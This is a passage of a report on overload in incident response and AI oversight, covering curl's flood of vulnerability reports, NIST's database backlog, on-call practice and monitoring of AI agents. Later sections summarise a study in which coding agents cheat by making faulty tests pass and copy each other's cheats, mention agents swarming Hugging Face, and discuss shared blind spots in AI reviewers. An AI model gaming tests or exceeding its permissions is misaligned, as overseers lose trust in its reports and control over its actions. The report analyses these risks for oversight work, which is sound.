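Longer trading hours will make it harder to have the right people available. NYSE Arca, one of NYSE's exchanges, is due to begin trading 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026, with temporary safeguards and revised rules for halts, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026). EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* reports that NYSE plans a session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. in which prices can move no more than 20%. A price limit works at any hour, but fewer traders would probably be awake to reconsider their orders during a halt at 3 a.m.

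## Software maintainers and vulnerability databases flooded with reports

Maintainers of widely used software can't stop others from looking for flaws in it, whereas a stock exchange can halt trading for 15 minutes. AI models first made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, and in 2026 they also made it easy to find real ones. Maintainers have to check both kinds of report. The people involved have described their backlogs in public, which is evidence that overload explains more here than it did at OpenAI or Knight Capital.

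### From a report to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. Someone who finds one normally tells the program's maintainers privately. The maintainers check the claim, judge how serious the flaw is and write a fix. When they release the fix, they publish the flaw under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Public databases add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products, which help companies decide what to fix first. Attackers can read the databases too, so users who are slow to update are at risk.

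Curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations. A team of seven handles its security reports. In 2025, someone usually answered a new report within an hour, but the team took anywhere from hours to several days to assess it, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2025). If the flaw is real, the fix is usually quick, but the team also has to work out when the flaw entered the code and write an advisory explaining it.

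When maintainers clear their queue faster, databases have more vulnerabilities to describe and users have more patches to install. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 CVEs had been published in 2026 by 18 November, or over 300 a day. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period a year earlier.

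Attackers are known to use only a small fraction of these flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA catalogues the ones they have used, and it added 324 in 2026 up to 27 November, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). The catalogue leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, but the gap between hundreds and 100,000 is wide enough to make triage worthwhile.

### The National Vulnerability Database

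NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), used to aim to analyse every CVE, but it fell behind in early 2024. The backlog of unanalysed entries grew from about 2,100 to nearly 30,000 by the end of that year, according to *NIST gives up enriching most CVEs*, an automatically updated summary on automated-website.pages.dev. These figures are only a rough guide, because NIST gave no total in its own announcement.

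NIST first tried to work faster. In 2025 it analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs, 45% more than in any earlier year. Its previous record was therefore about 29,000, and at that pace the backlog at the end of 2024 was about a year's work. NIST still didn't clear the backlog, because submissions kept rising. Ireland's contact tracers had a similar experience in mid-October 2020.

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every vulnerability in its database. It now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue, in software that federal agencies use and in software it classes as critical. It still lists the rest, but as "lowest priority". It no longer routinely adds its own severity score, and it re-analyses a changed entry only if it knows that the change matters. It also moved every backlogged entry published before 1 March 2026 into the category "Not Scheduled".

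NIST cleared much of the queue without analysing it, which was load shedding on a large scale. Companies that relied on the NVD now have to do more of the analysis themselves, and many will probably repeat each other's work. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. Users can request an analysis by email, which NIST will schedule as resources allow. CISA's catalogue is also a late signal, because it lists flaws only after attackers have used them. But at 42,000 analyses a year, NIST would have left more than half of 2026's CVEs unanalysed anyway, and choosing which ones to analyse is better than taking them in order of arrival.

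The backlog began before false AI reports became common at curl and about two years before the surge of genuine ones, so AI didn't start it. NIST says only that rising submissions were "part" of the reason it couldn't clear the backlog, and the cause given in the automated summary is budget constraints. AI has since become part of NIST's planning, and in August the agency asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered research, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026).

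### False reports at curl

curl began paying rewards for vulnerability reports in April 2019. By January 2024 it had received 415 reports, of which 64 (15%) described vulnerabilities and 77 were mostly ordinary bugs, according to the posts by Stenberg in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives*. The remaining two-thirds were neither, but the team could usually dismiss them quickly.

In 2025, the share of security reports to the curl project that described genuine vulnerabilities fell below 5%. About a fifth of the reports up to July were "AI slop", worthless text written by a model, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The other reports also got worse, perhaps because AI had misled the people who wrote them.

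Each report took three or four members of the curl team 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. In one week in July 2025, eight reports arrived, which meant 12 to 96 hours of work. Stenberg works on curl full time, but others on the team might have only three hours a week for it.

If each report takes *h* hours to check and a share *p* of reports is genuine, the team spends on average *h*/*p* hours checking reports for each real vulnerability it finds. Even at 1.5 hours per report, the team spends 10 hours per real vulnerability when 15% of reports are genuine and 30 hours when 5% are.

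In January 2026, curl received seven vulnerability reports within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. curl stopped paying rewards at the end of that month, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. It also moved its reporting from the vulnerability-reporting platform HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub, but moved back on 1 March because GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as comments hidden from reporters.

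The number of reports dropped sharply in February. From March it rose to about double the 2025 rate, but the worthless reports didn't come back. Removing the reward may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. HackerOne's figures for the previous year show that other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, had no comparable rise in reports. When Stenberg asked other maintainers in spring 2026, people from 27 projects said they were also getting more reports of higher quality, so better models probably did more than curl's change of policy to end the worthless reports.

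### Why a false report costs so much to refute

A true report can include proof, such as a short test that crashes the program, but to refute a false one, a maintainer has to look for every way it might be true. On 28 December 2023, curl received a neatly written report that described a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and proposed a fix. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, spent longer on it than he would have on a cruder report. He read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw, questioned the reporter repeatedly and closed the report that afternoon.

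Checking AI-generated vulnerability findings can cost far more than producing them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them all at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or $36 per finding, compared with about 9 cents to produce each one. The half-hour is an assumption, and a sensible team wouldn't check every finding, but even a tenth of that effort would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

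An adversary could deliberately flood a team with false reports, much as someone could flood a person who approves an agent's actions with requests. Suppose a team has 30 hours a week for reports and each takes three hours to check. A model could write ten plausible false reports in minutes, and checking them would take all 30 hours. A genuine report of a flaw the attacker was already using would have to wait behind them.

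Stenberg doesn't describe a deliberate attack like this on curl. Some reporters wanted the reward, and many seemed to believe they were helping. A crowd of careless reporters is in some ways harder to deal with than one attacker, because each person may send only one report, and banning them doesn't stop the next person from sending another.

### Genuine flaws in 2026

By May 2026, the curl project was getting more than one vulnerability report a day, and about 15% of that spring's reports had turned out to be real. That implies roughly one real vulnerability a week, compared with about one every ten weeks in the first half of 2025. Better reports meant more work, because maintainers have to write a patch and an advisory for each real vulnerability as well as check the report. Even filtering out every false report would not have solved this problem.

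The team's forecasts were repeatedly too low, as Woods's theory would predict. In April, Stenberg expected close to 50 published vulnerabilities for the year, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In late May the estimate was 55. By 18 September, curl had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting, according to Stenberg's weekly email of that date. It published 24 on 14 October, and another 19 are due with the 9 December release, which would bring the year's total to 88.

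Other software projects had a similar spring. Stenberg's slides list 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox and 127 in Chrome, up from 30. The slides don't show how many of these were found by AI.

Much of the work at curl came from companies that sell or build AI tools. In May, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model had found only one vulnerability in curl, of low severity. AISLE (2026), a security company whose own analyser found six, says this post prompted a wave of research that led to a release with a record 18 CVEs. Anthropic later found a much more serious flaw, only the third that curl had rated "high" since 2021. An attacker could use it to run code on a victim's machine, but only if the victim had a long series of bad luck.

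The maintainers handled that flaw in the traditional way, by bringing the next release forward, warning users a week ahead that a serious fix was coming, and keeping the details secret until the fix was available (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). This approach works for one serious flaw but is less suited to dozens of small ones.

After this, curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects and sends them what it finds. The first email arrived on 5 November and listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes entering them into curl's public tracker over several days to soften the effect on the team. The results were quite different from those of earlier reports:

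| Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 415 received by January 2024 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| 45 from OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

Nearly all of the findings identified something worth fixing, but most were bugs that no user had ever run into. The share of vulnerabilities was low partly because curl had decided to be stricter about what counts as one. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still pending on 18 November. In early December, Anthropic sent 25 more findings, all of low severity, and the team put them off until after the release, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 December. Anthropic chooses how many findings to send at once, so the maintainers have to pace the work themselves. Stenberg has suggested that curl may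 reconsider taking part.

### Refusing, postponing and sharing the work

For several months, the curl team kept up mainly by working harder. Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks, reported in May 2026 working more than ever, spending almost all of each day on security reports, and worrying about teammates. curl was still publishing releases, so users would have seen little sign of strain beyond the number of CVEs, as in the first phase of decompensation.

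Stenberg (2026) then announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the curl team would reduce its workload by refusing all vulnerability reports in July, except those from customers with paid support contracts. The team also delayed the next release by two weeks to leave time for reports that arrived in August. The pause turned away genuine reports as well as false ones, so anyone without a contract who found a serious flaw in July had to wait to report it.

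The feared pile-up didn't come at first. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 23 August that reports were still arriving slowly. But by early September the team had a long queue again, partly because it had stopped assessing reports for a few days to prepare a release. It cleared the queue a week later, and half a dozen new reports arrived almost at once. In mid-October, about ten reports a day arrived for several days. The July pause gave people a rest but didn't reduce the rate of later reports.

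On 26 October, curl began handling vulnerabilities of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, argues that this lets more people share the work, though it doesn't reduce the work per report. Over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. However, attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix is out. curl had considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but the CVE system has an appeals process, so another organisation could publish a flaw after curl had declined to give it a CVE number.

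Outsiders did come forward. By 21 November, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and Stenberg thinks the public reports gave newcomers more places to start. He also had to spend more time reviewing their contributions, according to the weekly email of 21 November. Even before the change, curl had limited each person to two open proposals at a time because the quality of AI-assisted contributions was uneven.

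### Filters and what they turn away

Usually nobody investigates a report after a filter rejects it, so it is hard to measure how many rejected reports were genuine. curl reduces this problem by explaining its rejections and publishing the reports. Since the autumn it has also invited outsiders to contest its assessments, and Stenberg (2026) says in *Scrutinize our assessments* that a convincing objection can reopen a case. No filter described here has a measured rate of wrongful rejection, but some of the evidence suggests what each would miss.

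Some of curl's early filters targeted AI use. The project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN. Banning reporters failed because they could open new accounts, and public ridicule helped only a little. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) says that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI, including those that described real vulnerabilities. An effective ban on AI would now block those valid reports too.

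Reputation scores have a similar weakness. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a project rejects their report, but a new user has little to lose. The person who sent the false buffer overflow report in 2023 had a decent score. A project could refuse reports from anyone without a good record, but that would shut out all first-time reporters, even those with good findings.

A reporting fee, refunded for valid reports, would make it expensive to send false ones in bulk. curl considered this but decided against it, so there is no direct evidence of how it would work. Stenberg expects a fee would deter some people with genuine findings, and that handling international payments and refunds would create more work. A fee would also do little to slow a well-funded company whose reports are mostly correct.

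Proof of exploitability used to be a good filter because it took skill to produce. Stenberg says a working demonstration now takes "just a prompt or two". All 45 of the OSS Scanner findings came with a reproducer, a test meant to trigger the problem, but only five described vulnerabilities. A reproducer can save maintainers time by showing that a bug exists, but someone still has to judge whether an attacker could exploit it. Requiring a complete attack would have excluded many minor flaws, but it might also have delayed the serious one in October, which was very difficult to turn into a full attack.

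AI pre-screening would be the least resource-intensive way to handle a large number of reports. Evidence from curl suggests that it could help separate real bugs from invented ones, but would be much less reliable at deciding which bugs are vulnerabilities. OSS Scanner labelled 45 bugs as vulnerabilities, and the maintainers agreed that five were. One finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

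Those errors were false alarms. A model used to reject reports would also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real flaws. Mythos's first scan gives some idea of the risk. It found one vulnerability in code where other researchers and tools later found dozens, so a model's failure to confirm a flaw is a poor reason to discard the report. curl already uses AI tools to review contributed code, but a maintainer still checks and approves every change.

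## What the cases share and whether they apply to AI

curl's maintainers knew they were overloaded and could point to the queue. In most of the other cases the trouble was harder to see, and extra staff would not always have prevented it. The table compares all seven, including what ran short first: attention, knowledge, authority or simply hands.

| Case | What arrived too fast or in too great a number | What ran out first | How the loss was hidden | What restored control |
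|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Hundreds of agents sharing each discovery | Knowledge, scattered across teams | Repairing the server looked like solving the problem | Stopping the runs, then pausing training |
| AI incidents reported late | Few incidents, buried in millions of unread records | Attention, which nobody had assigned | No alert, so no visible queue | Searching old records, cutting internet access |
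| People approving coding agents | Routine prompts, nearly all harmless | Attention | Careless approvals look like smooth work | Partly, a classifier that makes most decisions |
| Emergency department | Six critical patients in four hours, on top of 43 boarders | Equipped bays, then knowledge of who was there | Hallway beds had become normal | New priorities and probably a lull in critical arrivals |
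| Contact tracing in Ireland | Infections, growing every week | Hands | The number of calls kept rising | Dropping old cases, borrowing staff, fewer positive tests |
| Knight Capital | About 1,500 trades a second | Knowledge of the fault, with no rule for stopping | Unread emails and a monitor that showed no limits | Stopping the router after 45 minutes |
| Software maintainers and databases | Over 300 published flaws a day across all software | Expert hands | Releases continued while maintainers worked longer | Partly, refusing or postponing reports |

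The emergency department is the clearest case of decompensation. Staff absorbed one patient after another and then, within hours, lost track of who was in the unit. Ireland's tracers also kept up for weeks before their delays nearly doubled. In the spring of 2026, curl's team was in the first phase, coping by working longer hours, and it turned work away before anything visibly failed. NIST's database was also saturated, but its backlog was visible as it grew.

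Poor coordination explains more of what happened at OpenAI, where two groups of staff saw the agents' message board and the leaders who later rebuilt the server did not understand what the board meant. It also explains why the hospital units that Stephens and colleagues describe protected their own staffing at the emergency department's expense.

Monitoring was absent in Anthropic's cyber tests and largely ineffective at Knight. This problem doesn't fit any of the three patterns in Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, which illustrates them with urban firefighting and crisis management. Firefighters know there is a fire, whereas a team that hasn't heard of an incident can't adapt to it, however much margin it has.

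The approval gate is a mixed case. Anthropic's testers got worse at catching dangerous commands as the session went on, but they were already missing about five in six at the start.

Overload therefore explains a good deal of what happened in three of the four cases from outside AI, but much less in the three AI cases. The main exception among them is Anthropic's backlog of unvetted training environments. AI companies have published very little about how busy their responders are, so overload may have mattered more than the record suggests.

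### Data that would separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, a company would need to record five timestamps for each incident: when it happened, when an alert fired, when a person first looked, when someone able to stop the system heard about it, and when the system stopped. The most useful chart would plot time to triage (from the alert to the first look) against the number of alerts per person on duty.

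For an overloaded team, delay would barely increase with load at first and then rise steeply, as in the queueing example with one responder. In a poorly coordinated organisation, triage might be quick at any load, but delay might build up between the person who understands the problem and the person who can act, as at OpenAI after the alert of 27 June. Where there is no monitoring, most of the delay comes before anyone looks, as with Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

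Time to triage can also stay flat because people look less closely. To detect this, the company would need a second chart showing the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch at each workload level.

Of these cases, Ireland comes closest to having the data for the first chart. Its median tracing time nearly doubled when positive results rose sharply, then fell again after the health service dropped part of the queue and borrowed staff. This looks like overload, although three weekly figures are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

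Load and delay can also cause each other. Late tracing lets infections spread, which gives the tracers more work. A company would therefore learn most from periods when the load changed for a reason unrelated to delays, such as the launch of a large test or an engineer's holiday.

### Objections to resilience engineering

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, calls the main tenets of resilience engineering a collection of untested propositions and finds no peer-reviewed evidence that they improve safety. Cooper's main targets are Safety-II, a related approach that studies why work usually goes well, and two similar movements. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that the "Safety-I" that Safety-II claims to improve on bears little resemblance to anything safety engineers have done in at least 70 years.

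Cooper criticizes Woods's theory less, but does cite Woods's list of four meanings of resilience as a sign of confusion. The meanings are recovering from a shock, withstanding it, stretching to meet a surprise, and having a network that can keep adapting in future. Woods made the list to distinguish these meanings, and argues that the field's contribution is in the last two.

Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson (2015), in *On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety*, reviewed 61 journal articles and classed 41 of them as empirical, a category that includes case studies. But a case study can describe in detail how a team adapted without testing whether resilience engineering would have predicted it. Bergström and colleagues also note that some defend resilience engineering as novel, while critics see it as a restatement of high-reliability theory, an older body of work on organisations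 that run dangerous technology with few accidents.

They also found that the articles typically expect individuals to do the adapting. For a team overseeing AI agents, this could mean asking tired reviewers to be more resilient when the company could instead send them less work. Woods's theory is less open to this criticism because it strongly emphasizes help from neighbouring units.

Vague measures are a more serious problem for Woods's theory, because it depends on margin, which few organisations can measure. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) defines margin exactly for aircraft. It calls it capacity for maneuver, the range that the actuators, which move the control surfaces, have left before they saturate. In one of the paper's models, the pilot takes over from the autopilot when a trigger based on this quantity is reached. Some teams have a rough equivalent, such as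 the number of intensive care patients who could move to another ward at short notice. On-call engineers could count their uncommitted hours, but that would not show whether the person on duty understands the system that has just failed.

Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) concede in *Resilience Engineering* that the field's methods mostly analyse events afterwards, although it advocates foresight. Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. To know whether the crowding at the start of the emergency department's "free fall" evening was a useful warning, we would need to know how many other evenings began that way and ended normally. We would also need to know how many port sweeps like the one OpenAI's responders dismissed turned out to be harmless.

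The theory can also seem to fit any outcome, because anyone can say afterward that a team coped because it had enough margin or collapsed because it ran out. The theory explains the outcome only if someone estimated the margin beforehand. Numerical predictions make it easier to disprove and more useful. For example, the German contact-tracing model predicts how large an influx of infections a given number of tracers can contain, and an outbreak could prove that wrong. However, most of that prediction comes from epidemiology, and Woods's theory adds little beyond a name for the gap between load and capacity.

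Herrera and colleagues reply that approaches based on Woods's theory have begun to produce strategies that improve adaptive capacity in software engineering and railways. In the software work, staff at an internet business compared difficult incidents and used the comparison to adjust how they shared spare capacity.

The V250 railway study doesn't go that far. To guard against hindsight, Moerman and colleagues wrote down the patterns they expected before comparing them with the evidence. But they chose a project because it had failed, and they tested no rival theory. Of the 176 pieces of evidence they used, 46% were about relations between organisations and 31% were about the risk of saturation. Only 2%, or three or four items, bore on the basic proposition that every unit has limits. They caution against drawing conclusions from these shares, but the evidence seems to fit a badly coordinated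 project at least as well as a saturated one. They also recommend that managers use capacity for maneuver as a performance indicator, which would first require a way to measure it.

A tougher test would be to give researchers a mix of successful and failed projects without the outcomes, and ask them to pick out the failures from early estimates of margin. Until someone does this, Woods's theory is more useful as a source of questions for an oversight team than as evidence that the team was overloaded.

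### Pausing agents and copying overseers

Even a well-tested theory of hospital overload might not apply to AI agents. A company can usually pause its agents, much as a stock exchange can halt trading, but hospital staff can't stop providing care while they catch up. If 30 incidents are open and a team can handle three an hour, pausing the agents lets the team clear the queue in ten hours because no new incidents arrive.

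Someone still has to order a pause and be able to reach every agent, and OpenAI had trouble with both. Pausing will also become more disruptive as companies come to depend on agents. A company can delay a hacking test until Monday, but a bank can't stop its fraud-screening agent for the weekend unless something else screens the payments.

AI also lets teams add many more overseers. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, suggests that oversight may need AI assistance once there are too many interacting components for an analyst to reason about. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts would not have been feasible without AI.

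However, more AI reviewers mainly add attention. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective human oversight requires the power to intervene, access to relevant information, the authority to act and procedures to follow. AI reviewers can help provide the information, but a company still has to decide who may stop an agent and on what evidence. The people who receive the reviewers' findings can also become a bottleneck, as happened to the three METR and Redwood investigators when AI gave them more analysis than they could check.

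Copies of one model may also miss the same things. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables several safeguards that were meant to be independent. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, only 0.1% of harmful actions will get past all three. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares, just over 5% will, and adding more copies won't bring that below 5%.

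### What aviation suggests about layers of automation

Aviation has longer experience with automated systems that monitor each other. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) draws on Rayo and colleagues' (2025) re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They traced how the automation behaved during each event and how mismatches developed between the crew's role, the machines' roles and the actual situation.

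They found that when one automated system compensates for another's misbehaviour, it can hide the problem and also bring the aircraft into an unusual state from which the crew has even more difficulty recovering. Comair's autopilot similarly countered the effects of ice until it disconnected. Systems designed to handle failures can also fail. If they miss a fault, they delay the crew's diagnosis, and if they raise a false alert, they can prompt the wrong action. Complicated connections can turn backups into a single point of failure without anyone noticing. Too many alerts can hide the important ones, but most of the other problems listed concern what crews could see and control.

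Woods applies these lessons to AI agents and warns that more capable agents will do more damage when they misbehave. Woods also worries about literal-minded machines, an idea from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Such a machine acts sensibly given its model of the world, but the model doesn't match the world it is in. Anthropic's cyber tests, in which the models were wrongly told they had no internet access, are a partial example, though reckless reasoning also played a part.

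Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) describes how this could go wrong in an oversight team. It responds to a proposal that AI agents should handle a company's software incidents and page a person only when they encounter something new. According to the post, this will probably work in many cases, but eventually the agents will face an incident they can't solve and make it worse by trying to fix it. The people called in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still trying. Knight's staff also made their incident worse while trying to fix it, when they removed the good code from seven working servers.

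This is a forecast, and the aviation study supports it only in part. All eighteen events were abnormal, so they show how automation can make an emergency worse but not how often it prevents one. A crew can't pause an aircraft in flight, so the findings about time pressure apply less to agents that an operator can stop. The findings about masking apply more directly. An AI responder that restarts a failing service every hour would keep it available, but the engineers might never learn why it fails. A company that counts only outages would see no problem, as in the first phase of decompensation.

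### Cheating that spreads among agents

If agents copy each other's misbehaviour, incidents could multiply as infections do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Each agent was told not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

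Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions, which were labelled "accepted" if the code had passed the tests. Among agents that saw a cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one of the two problems Vaid used, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, a factor of about 1.4 per round.

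The contagion model fits these results only partly, because much of the cheating started without any contact. About 21 of a network's 191 ordinary agents (11%) cheated early on, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of them can't have copied it. Some may have been reacting to honest neighbours whose code kept failing. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when they had no teammates' work to look at. Instructions mattered too. Of 68 lone agents told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this.

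Epidemiologists distinguish between outbreaks that spread from person to person and outbreaks with a common source, such as food poisoning at a wedding. Vaid's agents seem to have had both kinds of problem, because they copied each other and also shared a faulty test and instructions that seemed to reward passing it.

The spread of cheating also depended on the problem. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though those networks also had a planted cheater. If Vaid's comparison of 44% with 2% includes both problems, it may exaggerate the contrast, because the 2% would cover many agents working on a problem where none cheated.

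The habit also did not last the way an infection does. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. The behaviour seems to have depended mostly on the conversation and the shared record, so clearing them might stop it. OpenAI unintentionally did this when it erased its agents' message board, but the agents soon made another. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter training data have a lasting effect.

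Some models were more susceptible than others. In all 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test and followed the rule. A swarm of copies of one susceptible model has no agent that reliably does this.

Vaid's test of an AI reviewer offers some reassurance about shared blind spots. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This was an easy case, since the rule was explicit and the cheat was visible in a short piece of code. Catching the cheats also didn't stop them from spreading. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, 59 cheated too, although nearly every cheat they saw was labelled "rejected". Contact tracing would have a similar problem if tracers found every case but isolated nobody.

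All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore can't show how often such outbreaks begin in ordinary use.

When many incidents do share a cause, overseers of AI agents can have an advantage that hospitals lack. Fifty critically ill patients need fifty beds, but if 30% of a network's 191 agents cheat on the same faulty test, an engineer can fix the source of all 57 incidents by repairing the test. That works only if someone recognises that the alerts share a cause. At OpenAI, nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. Withdrawing those tasks would probably have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat.

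## Organisational designs that keep spare capacity

An engineer can clear dozens of incidents at once by repairing the fault that causes them, but needs enough free time to notice that they have the same cause. Organisations protect that time in five main ways. They hold some working hours in reserve, borrow people from other teams, turn work away, stop systems that nobody has had time to check, or give part of the response to AI. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software outages and from transport, where nobody was trying to cause or hide the failure.

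### Held reserve

Google limits the workload of its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running. *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's book on the subject, puts the average incident at six hours of work, including diagnosis, repair, a written review and fixes to prevent a repeat. An engineer can therefore handle at most two in a 12-hour shift. In *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, a Google engineer calls the maximum number of incidents per shift a "fatigue limit". Google also caps operational work at half of an engineer's time, with at most a quarter on call, leaving at least half for engineering projects such as automation.

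Two incidents would fill a shift, so Google keeps spare capacity by aiming for a median of zero, with no incidents in at least half of all shifts. If incidents arrive at random and independently, this implies an average of no more than about 0.7 per shift, or roughly four hours of work in 12. Utilisation is then at most 35%, and no more than about one shift in 30 has more than two incidents. If the average rose to two, about a third of shifts would have more than two.

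The six hours include the review and the fixes, so the limit leaves time for the learning that busy teams tend to put off. It is expensive, though, because Google keeps two people on call at all times, and if each can spend only a quarter of their time on call, the team needs at least eight engineers.

The limit also depends on incidents being roughly average in size. Google counts all alerts with the same root cause as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents might be a single incident by that definition, although it took the responders far longer than six hours.

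Google's account describes its own practice and doesn't compare teams that have these limits with teams that don't. Google's *On-Call* describes a hypothetical team whose engineers had five incidents per shift and no time to find root causes. Google's *Identifying and Recovering from Overload* has two real cases, one of which shows how a team can lose its spare capacity without anyone deciding to give it up. A team in Zürich took on several noisy new services around the time that two of its members left. Alerts per shift rose so gradually that nobody noticed. When the engineers said they were overloaded, their manager, who ran two other teams and was never on call for this one, disagreed, and the overload went on for months.

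Too little work can also be a problem. Google warns that engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the systems they look after, and only discover during an incident what they have forgotten. It wants each engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, and it runs role-played incidents and an annual disaster exercise. People overseeing reliable AI agents would need similar practice.

Keeping spare capacity works well when incidents increase slowly enough for the company to keep up by hiring. If incidents doubled every quarter, they would soon use up the spare capacity.

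### Mutual aid

The Zürich team was half of a larger group whose other half, in Sydney, was coping well. Sydney engineers covered some of Zürich's shifts and noticed the strain on their colleagues. Zürich also returned one service to the developers who had built it, which Google calls "giving back the pager". The developers answer its alerts until the service is reliable enough for the operations team to take back.

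Putting developers on call for the AI agents they build could work well, because they can do the most to reduce the agents' incidents. A developer who has to answer an agent's alerts at 3 a.m. has a strong reason to fix whatever causes them. The arrangement would work less well for judging whether an agent's behaviour is acceptable, since developers may be too willing to excuse it.

Helpers need to know the system before they can help. Most of Google's reliability teams give new hires three to nine months before they go on call. When Google set up a team of seven in California to take over three services from a team in Washington State, the new team's more experienced members spent a month shadowing the old team's shifts. The new team took over after three months, with the old team as backup. A company that starts looking for helpers during an incident will therefore probably find people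 who can do only the simplest tasks. Related teams at Google often back each other up, which keeps their knowledge current without a separate rota.

Examples of help between companies are harder to find. When the note-taking company Evernote moved its service to Google's cloud, it arranged for alerts about serious problems to go to Google's engineers as well as its own. According to Evernote's account in Google's *On-Call*, this shortened recovery because some causes lay in parts of the cloud that Evernote's staff couldn't easily see. But Evernote gives no figures, and Google was helping a customer, whereas Woods's theory involves reciprocity. To help each other this way, competing AI companies would have to share details of their failures. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their evidence only after the attack was over.

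Mutual aid fails when everyone needs help at the same time. If two teams are each overloaded on 5% of days, and their overloaded days are unrelated, both will be overloaded on about one day a year. If the same faults affect both teams, it could be 18 days. Woods warns of "wide swath" outages, in which one breakdown disables many services that seem unrelated, and points to several within about a month in late 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure and Cloudflare. A flaw in a widely used AI model could similarly overload all the companies that run agents on it. The best partner is a team that understands the system but doesn't depend on the same model or cloud provider, and such teams may be rare.

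### Load shedding

Engineers may need to shed load even after they have fixed the cause of an incident. On 20 October 2025, engineers at AWS, which rents computing power to other companies, repaired the original fault in an outage within three hours. They then took more than 11 hours to restore EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, to normal.

The fault was in the automation that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two copies of a program were updating the addresses at the same time. One had fallen behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old set. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address, so other programs couldn't connect to it.

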